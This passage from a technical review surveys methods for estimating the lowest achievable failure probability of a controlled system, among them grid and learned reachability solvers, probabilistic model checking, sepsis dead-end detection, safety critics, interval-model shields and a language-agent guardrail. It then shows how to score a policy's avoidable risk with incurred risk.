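where x′ is the state that the system reaches after Δ. This is the car-and-wall backup with the sign reversed and a margin in place of 0 and 1. As Δ shrinks, it turns into a partial differential equation, and grid solvers approximate that equation directly.

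The difficulty is the number of grid points, which grows exponentially with dimension. With 51 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system has about 133,000 grid points and a four-dimensional one has 6.8 million. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved problems of these sizes in 9 and 222 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. Six dimensions would need 17.6 billion points, or about 70 GB for one copy of V in single precision, and the 13 dimensions of a standard quadrotor model would need more than 10^22 points. Weekly and Bayen write that their solver reduces only the constant factors in this growth, and they recommend other methods above four dimensions. But they wanted to recompute V many times a second on a moving robot. An evaluator who can wait overnight can handle up to about five dimensions, which *Cooptimizing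 Safety and Performance* gives as the usual limit.

Even grid solutions need checking, because a solver's default settings can change the result. On a three-dimensional problem about two aircraft, Weekly and Bayen's solver and an established one disagreed on four of roughly 11,200 unsafe cells. On a four-dimensional pursuit problem, their solver's unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the established solver's. Two default settings caused the difference, including one for extending V beyond the edge of the grid. Matching the settings cut the difference to 0.6% or less.

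#### Learned approximations

Above five or six dimensions, researchers train a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled points. DeepReach, published in 2021, is the usual starting point. The network can overestimate or underestimate safety. Jang and Xiao (2026) warn in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a learned value function can therefore label unsafe states as safe without any sign of error.

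Givens and colleagues changed the training so that the network would mostly err on the side of caution. Their method, ConDR, penalises the network for violating the equation in the dangerous direction and aims for a small safety margin ε beyond it. They compared ConDR with DeepReach on the two-aircraft problem, in its three-dimensional form and in an equivalent six-dimensional form. The correct answer is known for both forms.

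| | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Overlap with the true unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach, 3D | 0.22% | 0.59% | 0.939 |
| ConDR, 3D | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.929 |
| DeepReach, 6D | 1.23% | 0.32% | 0.950 |
| ConDR, 6D | 0.06% | 0.65% | 0.924 |

Overlap is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is perfect.

ConDR's caution suits a safety filter, but, like a worst-case assumption, it is lenient when used to judge a policy. If the network labels a safe state unsafe, failures from that state are not counted against the policy. ConDR makes this error more often than DeepReach, about twice as often in six dimensions. The opposite error, labeling an unsafe state safe, counts a failure against the policy that no controller could have prevented.

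Givens and colleagues' theory suggests a way to avoid both errors. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. A state is therefore guaranteed to be safe if the result is positive and unsafe if it is −ετ or less, and the evaluator can leave the states in between undecided. With their settings for the aircraft (ε = 0.02 and τ = 1), the undecided band is 0.02 wide, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. A trained network only approximates the exact solution, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. The network's value was at or below the true one in 96% of states in three dimensions and 99% in six.

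A network that labels states accurately can also still control the aircraft poorly. Givens and colleagues used each network as a filter that took over from a simple controller at the edge of the learned unsafe set. They started the aircraft only from states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe, so every collision was avoidable. In three dimensions, against a pursuer that always turned towards its target, the collision rate was 4.6% with DeepReach and zero with ConDR. In six dimensions, against a stronger, learned pursuer, it was 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR, even though ConDR had mislabelled so few unsafe states. An evaluator who used the six-dimensional ConDR filter as the reference controller would set the standard well below the best achievable safety.

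Average accuracy can hide errors at the boundary of the safe set, which is where faults happen. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested learned methods on a 40-dimensional system with a known solution. A version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated control runs had an overlap of 0.983 with the set of states that its own controller kept safe, the highest of the four methods. But on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space, its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 and was missing on 9. The paper's own method had a lower overlap, 0.963, but got the number of curves wrong on only 27 slices and always drew a boundary. The bad slices make up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so they barely affect the average, even if a policy's failures lie in one of them.

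Lee and colleagues had no correct answer to compare against for a quadrotor with 13 dimensions, so they could check the learned functions only by running their controllers. The controller failed from 0.24% of the states that their method classified as safe, and the corresponding figure for the DeepReach variant was 0.14%. In a model with no random or hostile disturbance, one safe run proves that the state was safe over that horizon, however poor the network is, but a failed run does not prove that the state was unsafe, because another controller might have succeeded. To show that a failure was avoidable, the evaluator can therefore use the network to suggest a controller and simulate it from the same state. Simulation can also be used on systems that are far too large to check on a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), for example,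 describes a learned filter for a model racing car with more than 16,000 input values, and a simulator can check whether that car avoids the wall.

### Models with probabilities

To compute V_min itself, an evaluator can use a probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how the open-source model checker Storm works. The user describes the system in a short program and labels the failure states. Storm expands the description into a list of states and transitions, and the user then asks for the minimum probability of ever reaching a failure state, written `Pmin=? [F "failure"]`.

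Before doing any arithmetic, a model checker typically analyses the model as a graph. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes how this step finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. For the minimum failure probability these are the viability kernel and the dead ends. Finding them requires only knowing which outcomes are possible, so elimination works here too. The remaining states need numerical work, for which there are three standard methods:

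- Value iteration applies the averaging backup again and again until the numbers settle.
- Policy iteration computes the exact values for one policy, improves the policy wherever another action is better, and repeats until no improvement is possible.
- Linear programming treats each V_min(s) as an unknown x_s. It makes the sum of the unknowns as large as possible while keeping x_s ≤ Σ P(s′ | s,a) · x_s′ for every action, with failure states fixed at 1 and the kernel fixed at 0.

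The linear program must fix the failure probability at 0 for every state in the kernel. Otherwise, it would assign a parked car a failure probability of 1, because the car's only constraint is x ≤ x.

Volk and colleagues' running example is a children's board game in which players must pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. On each turn they throw a die. Four faces each give a particular fruit, one moves the raven, and one lets the players choose the fruit, which is their only decision. The model has about 22,500 states. The best strategy wins with probability 0.6314, so if losing counts as failure, V_min at the start is 0.3686. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds.

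A model checker can also evaluate a fixed policy. Fixing the policy leaves only random outcomes, and Storm computes the probability that they lead to failure. Volk and colleagues calculated that the best strategy for winning picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a strategy designed for picking the cherries. If failure means missing the cherries, the first strategy has a failure probability of 0.227 against a V_min of 0.088, so its safety gap is 0.139. The same two queries give the safety gap of any policy whose action the evaluator can look up in every state.

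The accuracy of value iteration depends on its stopping rule. An ordinary program stops when an update changes the estimate very little, but the estimate may still be far from the true value. For example, a machine might fail with probability one in ten million at each step, finish safely with the same probability, and otherwise carry on. Its true failure probability is 0.5, but the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program that stops at changes below one in a million stops there. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) calls the ordinary method unsound for this reason and tests two sound alternatives in Storm. One of them, interval iteration, also computes a decreasing upper bound, so the true value is always between two known numbers. Sound methods can also be fast. Another one, optimistic value iteration, took 0.018 seconds on the orchard game.

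Loose precision settings can even make a policy appear safer than the safest possible one. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision from 10^−6 to 0.1, the best winning probability came out as 0.5815, which would put V_min at 0.4185. A strategy that loses 40% of its games would then have a gap of about −0.02, when its true gap is 0.03. A negative gap is always a sign of an error, because no policy can go below the minimum in the same model.

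Storm can also limit what the reference controller knows. In a variant of the game, someone steals fruit before the start and the players cannot see how much is left on each tree. The reference controller wins with probability 0.6657 with full information and 0.6599 without it, so the missing information accounts for about 0.006 of any gap. When information is hidden, Storm returns lower and upper bounds on the winning probability, which agree to five decimal places here.

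The probabilities in the model matter much more. Volk and colleagues replaced the 1/6 chance of each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best strategy wins with probability 0.796 if the die is as favourable as that range allows, and 0.432 if it is as unfavourable as the range allows. V_min could therefore be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.57. Estimating the chance of a single face to within 1/36, with 95% confidence, would take about 700 throws.

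## Estimating the best achievable safety from data

The orchard game has written rules, so the die was the only uncertain part of its model. Hospitals and roads have no such rules, and an evaluator may have only recorded runs, which show the state the system was in, the action somebody took and what happened next. The evaluator can still estimate V_min from these records, but the estimate will contain errors, and it matters whether they make it too high or too low.

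Suppose a policy fails in 20% of runs from a state where the true V_min is 0.10. Its safety gap is 0.10, so half of its failures are excess. If an evaluator estimates V_min at 0.02, the estimated gap is 0.18, which includes failures that no controller could have prevented. An estimate of 0.18 reduces the gap to 0.02 and leaves out failures that a better policy would have avoided. Most of the methods below come from work on building safer controllers, where overestimating V_min is the cautious error, as it is with ConDR. The same error makes an evaluation too lenient to the policy being tested.

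### Learning the minimum risk from hospital records

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its method, Dead-end Discovery, uses two decision processes with the same states, treatments and transition probabilities but different rewards. The first gives −1 when a patient dies, the second gives +1 when a patient recovers, and all other rewards are 0. Neither discounts later rewards.

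In the first process, the total reward is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who recovers, so the expected total is minus the probability of death. Let Q_D(s,a) be the highest expected total after treatment a in state s. Then the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment is Q_min(s,a) = −Q_D(s,a). Fatemi and colleagues prove that this probability is the sum of the chance of immediate death, the chance of entering a dead end, and the chance of dying later despite the best possible care.

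For example, suppose treatment A leads to a dead end with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state in which 20% of patients die even with the best care. Then −Q_D for A is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If treatment B leads to a dead end with probability 0.05 and otherwise to a state in which 10% die even with the best care, −Q_D for B is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. V_min is the lower of the two, 0.145, so giving A adds 0.28 − 0.145 = 0.135 to the incurred risk.

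The second process gives Q_R(s,a), the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so in theory the second process adds no information. In practice, two separately trained networks make different errors, and the researchers use the second to confirm the dead ends that the first finds.

The paper also sets a rule for choosing treatments, called the security condition. If a treatment leads to immediate death or a dead end with probability λ or more, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, a treatment with an 80% chance of such an outcome should get at most 20% of the choices. A policy satisfies the condition if it never gives a treatment a higher probability than 1 + Q_D(s,a). The rule suits its purpose of steering a policy away from dangerous treatments, but it is a poor standard for judging a policy.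 In the earlier example, B is the safest treatment available, yet a doctor who always gives it breaks the rule because B has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. An evaluator should compare the Q_D values of the treatments instead.

#### The sepsis results

The sepsis records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two others learned Q_D and Q_R. The training rule evaluates the state after each recorded treatment as if the patient received the best treatment from then on, whatever the doctors actually did. The result is therefore an estimate of the minimum risk instead of the risk under ordinary care.

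However, taking the lowest of many noisy risk estimates tends to make V_min too low, which makes the doctors' choices look worse than they were. If all 25 treatments carry a true risk of 0.20 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.10 on average. Fatemi and colleagues used a training method that reduces this bias, and they judged each state by the median value of its treatments instead of the best one. The median is more stable, but it overstates V_min whenever a few treatments really are much safer than the rest.

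A patient was red-flagged when Q_D fell below −0.25 and Q_R below 0.75. By this test, about 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The false-positive rate at 24 hours was 0.6%. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The flags clearly separate patients who are likely to die from those who are not. They are weaker evidence that a death was unavoidable or that a treatment was a mistake. In a true dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. A value of −0.25, taken literally, means a 75% chance of survival with the best care, and the paper warns against reading red flags as exact dead ends. The 12% figure also depends on a fixed threshold. If every available treatment had a Q_D of −0.3, the doctor's choice would be flagged even though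 no other treatment was better.

Another analysis in the paper is closer to a relative comparison. It follows 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, from 24 hours before each patient's first flag to 16 hours after it. The two groups had similar estimated values before the flag and diverged afterwards. In both groups, the treatments the doctors gave scored well below the fifth-best of the 25 options. If the estimates are right, doctors chose treatments with avoidable risk, even for patients who survived.

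#### What the records leave out

The estimates may be wrong because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose half of the patients in some recorded state are severely ill, but the record doesn't show it. Severe cases die 50% of the time and mild ones 10%, and the dose of a drug makes no difference. If doctors give the high dose to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, 42% of high-dose patients die, compared with 18% of low-dose patients. A network trained on these records would estimate V_min as 0.18, but the true figure is 0.30 whatever the dose. The doctors would then appear to have caused deaths that they could not have prevented.

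Records can also make deaths look inevitable when they were not. If doctors never tried a treatment in some state, the data contain no evidence that it would have worked, and the network has to extrapolate from other patients. Decisions to stop treatment can also bias the estimate, because the study dates death from the last recorded point of care, which can be when staff disconnect life support or when a patient asks for treatment to end. The study cites notes about moving one patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation of a dead end, but such notes record the doctors' judgment that the patient could not recover, and acting on that judgment makes death more likely. A network trained on these cases can learn a high V_min that reflects the doctors' pessimism.

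Patient outcomes can't show whether a flag was correct, because a flagged patient who dies might have lived with another treatment, and one who lives may have been lucky. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation probably still occurs. They did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against, and they leave working out the causal relationships between treatments and outcomes to later work.

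*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the method in two ways and compares the new version with the original on a newer set of sepsis records, in which about 13.5% of the patients died. The new version learns a distribution of outcomes and judges each treatment by the average of the worst part of that distribution. It also adds a penalty that makes the estimates more conservative. Both changes suit an early warning system, but neither gives an estimate of V_min that an evaluator can subtract from a failure rate. For example, if a treatment carries a 5% risk of death and the score averages the worst tenth of outcomes, half of those outcomes are deaths, so the score is 0.5 instead of 0.05.

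### Safety critics measure a particular policy

In robotics, a common tool is the safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. It is easy to mistake its output for Q_min. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a critic to estimate the discounted probability of failure if the robot takes action a now and then follows its current policy π:

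Q_risk(s,a) = γ · E[Q_risk(s′,a′)], with a′ chosen by π,

outside the failure states, where the value is 1. Dead-end Discovery uses the safest next action at this point, while Recovery RL uses whatever action π would take. A critic trained on one policy's data in this way measures that policy's risk, not the minimum.

The robot on the ice shows how much this matters. Its careless policy crosses all three patches and falls with probability 0.271. An accurate, undiscounted critic for that policy would give 0.271 for crossing the first patch and 0.19 for walking round it, because the policy would still cross the other two. An evaluator who took the lower figure as V_min would compute a safety gap of 0.081. The true V_min is 0.1 and the true gap is 0.171, so the evaluator would miss more than half of the excess risk.

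Discounting has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. With a γ of 0.95, a certain failure 20 steps away counts as only 0.36 instead of 1. A discounted critic's estimate can therefore be above or below V_min, and it is impossible to tell which from its output alone.

Recovery RL uses the critic to decide which of two policies acts. A task policy, which ignores safety, proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds a set limit, a recovery policy trained to choose actions that the critic scores as low-risk acts instead. The critic trains first on examples of failures, which people can collect under supervision, then keeps learning from the robot's own runs. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to failures over all of training. The ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a surgical robot that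 steered around obstacles using camera images.

These results show that the critic was useful for deciding when to intervene, but not that it measured the best achievable safety. In most tasks, the recovery policy was in control when failures happened. Either the robot had already reached a state from which no policy could save it, or the recovery policy was too weak, and the critic cannot distinguish the two. There is some evidence that the recovery policy was too weak. In tasks where the robot had to pull out a block without toppling the others, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that did not.

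*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains the critic until its estimates settle, and only then trains a recovery policy to minimise them. An evaluator could run the finished recovery policy from the states in question, as with the learned controllers in the previous section. Apart from sampling error, the policy's failure rate is an upper bound on V_min.

### Learning the viability kernel

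An evaluator can try to learn which states are inside the viability kernel instead of estimating probabilities. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the elimination procedure from the previous section to recorded data. In each round, their method, MoViL, labels a recorded transition positive if it involved no failure and ended in a state not yet eliminated. A network then estimates, for each state, the probability that an action like those in the records would earn a positive label. MoViL eliminates states whose estimated probability is below a threshold, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments.

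Removing a state by mistake is worse than keeping one by mistake, because a wrongly kept state can still be removed in a later round, while a removed state never returns and its absence can cause its neighbours to be removed too. MoViL therefore does not remove a recorded state if the actual run stayed safe from there for at least as many steps as there have been rounds. The labels are always 0 or 1, so a danger many steps away keeps its full weight, unlike in a discounted critic.

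Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They compared the learned sets with a grid solution that the methods did not see. FISOR, an earlier method, learns discounted values from the same data, while FVI needs a model of the car.

| Method | Viable states called unviable | Unviable states called viable | Training time |
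|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.62% | 0.42% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 5.52% | 0.00% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.91% | 0.21% | 2,985 s |

FISOR never labeled an unviable state viable in this test, but it labeled about one in 18 viable states unviable. Using its labels to judge a policy would therefore excuse every failure from those states. MoViL's errors were small in both directions. Half of the test positions were in a ring around the obstacle, where errors are most likely.

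The data were unusually helpful, though, because the 200,000 recorded transitions came from random steering and so included many good and bad choices in similar states. Real records often show little but the habits of a few operators. If the only way to avoid a wall at some speed and distance is to brake hard, and drivers in the records did so one time in 20, the positive share is 0.05 and MoViL drops the state. The protection rule keeps the exact states from which a driver braked in time, but not nearby states. For deterministic systems with small enough estimation errors, Wang and Zhang's theorem guarantees that the learned set contains no unviable states, but it guarantees the inclusion of viable states only if the recorded behaviour supports them well enough. A crash from a state outside the learned set may therefore have been avoidable by an action that the records rarely include.

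On 17 standard robotics and driving tasks, MoViL screened the actions of a policy that imitated the best recorded runs. Costs stayed within the limit of 1 on every task, averaging 0.04 and 0.03 on the two groups of tasks. The viability kernel isn't known for these tasks, so the results are evidence that MoViL is a good safety filter but only indirect evidence that its estimated set is accurate.

Eisele and colleagues handle missing data more cautiously. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the system and a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside that model, where failures do no harm. The filter has to avoid failure states and regions where the model is too uncertain. The filtered policy then collects real data, which improves the model and shrinks the uncertain region, so the next filter can be less restrictive. They tested it on balancing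 a pole on a cart while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. On both tasks, it cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other methods, and no run of the cart task had more than one failure.

An evaluator who used this filter's set of safe states would count uncertain states as unsafe. Early on, most of the state space is uncertain, so most failures would look unavoidable. As data accumulated, the set would grow, and an unchanged policy would get a worse evaluation. The problem may persist in large systems, since Eisele and colleagues found it hard to expand the certain region efficiently on the walker.

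### Bounds instead of a single estimate

None of these methods gives an evaluator a margin of error for V_min. Interval models do. An interval model is a Markov decision process in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed set of records. They assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the data contain N cases of action a in state s, each transition probability gets a range of ± η around its estimate, where

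η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N ).

Here δ_T is the acceptable chance of error for one transition. The researchers choose a total chance of error, 0.1 in their experiments, and divide it equally among all the transitions. The true model then lies within all the ranges at once with probability at least 0.9.

A model checker can compute the best achievable safety under the least favourable probabilities in the ranges. Galesloot and colleagues prove that this value is a lower bound on the true best achievable safety with the same confidence, so it gives an upper bound on V_min. The most favourable probabilities give a lower bound on V_min. Their experiments require the policy to reach a goal as well as avoid harm, so never reaching the goal counts as a failure, but the method also works for avoiding harm alone.

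Bounds on V_min give bounds on the safety gap. If the policy's failure probability is F and V_min lies between L and U, the gap lies between F − U and F − L. For example, suppose a policy fails in 0.20 of runs from a state where V_min is between 0.05 and 0.15. The gap is then between 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 and 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so between a quarter and three quarters of the failures were avoidable. If the policy failed in only 0.12 of runs, the same subtraction would give −0.03 to 0.07. The true gap cannot be negative, so the range would be 0 to 0.07, and we could not conclude from the data that any failure was avoidable.

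The policy's failure rate F is also an estimate. With 80 failures in 400 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.24. Including this uncertainty widens the range for the gap from 0.05–0.15 to 0.01–0.19. If the bounds on V_min have 90% confidence, this wider range has at least 85% confidence.

Subtracting one range from another can also give a needlessly wide result when both depend on the same unknown. Suppose the chance of falling on each patch of ice is between 0.05 and 0.15. The careless robot's failure probability then ranges from 0.143 to 0.386, and V_min from 0.05 to 0.15. Subtracting these ranges puts the gap between −0.007 and 0.336. But the careless robot and the reference controller face the same ice, so the gap can be computed separately for each possible chance of falling. It then ranges from 0.093 to 0.236, which is entirely above zero, so some falls were avoidable.

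Tight bounds require a lot of data. In a model with 800 uncertain transitions and a 0.1 total chance of error, narrowing every range to ±0.05 takes about 1,940 samples of each action in each state, and narrowing it to ±0.01 takes about 48,400. The remaining uncertainty grows over long runs. If the unavoidable risk per step is between 0.001 and 0.003, V_min over 100 steps is between 0.10 and 0.26.

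#### When the data come from a cautious policy

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update an interval model while the agent is still learning. In their example, an action has between a 10% and 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% bound and allows it. An evaluator should report the safety gap under both bounds.

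Blocking an action also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the estimate. Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield did not always lead to a safer policy. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the ranges estimated for that route narrowed and it looked safer than routes the agent had barely tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route. An evaluator working from such records could easily conclude that the familiar route was the best available. To reduce the problem, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield when exploring at random, 5% of the time.

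More data cannot fix a horizon that is too short. In another of their tasks, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policies failed in 40.1% of runs when the shields looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, and never failed when the shields looked ahead 100 steps or more.

Interval models also depend on the list of possible transitions. If black ice is missing from the list, no interval accounts for it, and the bounds can be wrong at any sample size. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) does not require this list. Its method arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges points whose later observations do not differ significantly, producing a model with states and probabilities learned from the data. It then computes the safety of each action relative to the safest one available. However,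 the probabilities are single estimates without error bounds. Merging two situations that only look alike gives each a blend of the two risks, which can move V_min in either direction.

### Agents that act through language

Language models now act as agents that browse websites, make purchases and control other software. Such a system has too many states to list, but a network can learn a safety value from text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to do this in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. It replaces actions that have a negative value with its own.

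In the main test, the agent reads a written description of the scene and chooses from a short list of steering commands to guide a simulated car past obstacles. The researchers trained a reference controller with a similar method but gave it the car's true state.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
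| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The reference controller's failure rate is achievable, so V_min averages at most about 0.132, and ReGuard's safety gap is at least 5.6 percentage points by the full-information standard. The gap could be larger because the reference controller is a learned policy, and some of its failures may have been avoidable. By the same reasoning, at least 46 percentage points of GPT-5's failure rate were avoidable. GPT-5 is a 2025 model that had little time to reason and no training for the task, so its result is a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

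ReGuard's classification of states as recoverable or not closely matched the reference controller's, with an F1 score of 0.99 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). But when ReGuard allowed an action and its own recovery policy then failed, it had detected the danger in only 56% of cases. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. This is a serious fault in a guardrail but matters less in an evaluator, because V_min depends on what the best controller could do, not on what ReGuard's recovery policy can do.

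Another monitor was trained to check only whether the next action would cause a failure. It did little to raise the success rate, even though its recovery policy failed in only 16.2% of runs when given control throughout. The monitor often intervened after the car could no longer avoid a collision. Labels based on the next step alone therefore make V_min look too low in states where a fault has just happened.

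In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. An evaluator can identify unavoidable failures in this test without a learned value, by checking whether the starting cart would still be over budget without its five most expensive items.

Most tasks for language agents are more complicated than this, and in many the outcome depends on people. In a third test, ReGuard gave driving advice to another language model that played the driver. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. Runs failed 15.1% of the time with an ordinary driver and 46.5% with one that listened only to advice that seemed urgent. V_min for an adviser includes the risk that the driver ignores even the best advice, so estimating it requires a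 model of the driver as well as the road. Pandya and colleagues could simulate both. They note that their training method needs a reliable simulator, which many agent tasks still lack.

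## Turning the comparison into a score

An evaluator who has V_min and Q_min, exactly or as estimates, still has to choose which number to report. The simplest is the safety gap at the start of the run,

F(s₀) − V_min(s₀),

where F(s₀) is the probability that the tested policy fails from the starting state s₀. A gap of 0.1 means ten extra failures per 100 runs. It could describe a policy that fails in 10% of runs when it need never fail, or one that fails in 90% when even the safest policy fails in 80%, so V_min should appear beside it. The gap also gives no hint of which decisions caused the extra failures.

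### Splitting the failure probability

Incurred risk provides that detail, and it adds up to exactly the safety gap. We can see why by following V_min through a run of T decisions that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The state includes the time remaining, and a system that has failed stays failed.

1. At the end there is nothing left to decide, so V_min(s_T) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Its average over all runs of the policy is therefore F(s₀).
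2. In any run, the final value equals the starting value plus all the changes along the way: V_min(s_T) = V_min(s₀) + Σ [V_min(s_t+1) − V_min(s_t)]. The values in between cancel.
3. After action a_t in state s_t, the average of V_min(s_t+1) is Q_min(s_t, a_t), by the definition of Q_min.

Averaging the equation in step 2 over all runs, with E for the average, gives

F(s₀) = V_min(s₀) + E Σ [Q_min(s_t, a_t) − V_min(s_t)].

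No policy could remove V_min(s₀). The sum is the incurred risk, which the policy itself adds. For the robot that crosses all three patches of ice in the example from Heck and colleagues, the equation gives a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.271. No term in the sum can be negative, because V_min(s) is the smallest Q_min in state s. Good decisions therefore can't make up for an earlier bad one and can at best avoid adding more risk.

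Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the performance difference lemma. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) states it almost identically, with rewards in place of failures. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation for discounted rewards, weighting the decision at step t by γ^t. An evaluator with discounted estimates has to use these weights too. The total is then the excess in discounted failure probability, which is smaller than the excess in the failure rate if failures come late.

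The same total can be divided among the decisions in different ways. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states the lemma for any two policies, so an evaluator can swap them. The swapped version follows the safest policy's path and measures how much each safe choice gains if the tested policy takes over afterwards. On the ice, walking round the first patch gains 0.081 and walking round the second gains 0.09. Incurred risk assigns 0.09 to the first crossing and 0.081 to the second, so both versions add up to 0.171. In the swapped version, avoiding the first patch gains less because the tested policy might still fall on the second.

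Heck and colleagues define a related score called incurred safety, which starts from the most dangerous policy and credits each decision for being safer than that. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to cross the first patch, its incurred risk is 0.045 and its incurred safety is 0.0405. Incurred risk is usually more natural for judging a policy, since it doesn't discount a careless decision on the assumption that another will follow.

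### Scoring recorded runs

Each change in V_min during a run has a part due to the decision, Q_min(s_t, a_t) − V_min(s_t), and a part due to chance, V_min(s_t+1) − Q_min(s_t, a_t). When a robot crosses the first patch, its decision raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.19. Chance then adds 0.81 if the robot falls or subtracts 0.09 if it gets across. Incurred risk counts only the decision, so the crossing gets the same score whether or not the robot falls.

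Leaving out luck makes the score much less noisy than a count of failures. The careless robot's incurred risk is 0.09 in runs where it falls on the first patch and 0.18 in all others, with a standard deviation of 0.027. The outcome, scored 1 for a fall and 0 for none, has a standard deviation of 0.44. If V_min and Q_min are exact, counting falls would therefore take about 270 times as many runs as averaging incurred risk to measure the gap equally precisely.

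If the Q_min and V_min values are only estimates, small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose every state offers two equally safe actions, and a network estimates the Q_min of each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.001. The estimate for the chosen action will exceed the lower of the two estimates by 0.00056 on average. Over 1,000 decisions, that adds up to an incurred risk of 0.56, even though the policy never chose a less safe action. The evaluator can use the identity to check the estimates by running the policy many times, subtracting V_min(s₀) from its failure rate and comparing the result with the average incurred risk. A large difference means some of the estimates are wrong.

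Another easy mistake is to use the weights from Heck and colleagues' definition of incurred risk, which covers a single path and multiplies each term by the probability of the path up to that point. They prove that the result can't exceed the policy's safety gap. The weights suit their purpose, which is to let a shield track how much extra risk a policy has already taken. An evaluator who averages over recorded runs should leave them out, because likely paths already appear more often in the records. Including them would give the robot an average of 0.163 instead of 0.171. In a large system, where almost every path is very unlikely, the weights would remove nearly all the risk after the first few decisions from the average.

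### The error in averaging over states

Averaging the safety gap over every state the policy visits can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road that is always safe or a one-way bridge with a 0.5 chance of collapsing at the far end. It chooses the bridge, then makes nine more decisions, all as safe as possible. At the state where it chooses the bridge, V_min is 0 and the gap is 0.5. At the nine states on the bridge, V_min is 0.5 and the gap is zero, because the safest policy would do no better from there. The average gap is 0.05, even though the robot fails half the time. Incurred risk is 0.5, all of it from choosing the bridge.

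If the bridge takes 99 further decisions instead of nine, the average falls to 0.005. Now suppose the robot makes nine harmless decisions first and turns on to the bridge at the tenth. The gap is 0.5 at all ten states because the mistake still lies ahead, so the average is also 0.5. This is ten times the average in the original ten-decision case, because the same mistake comes last instead of first. Incurred risk is 0.5 in both cases.

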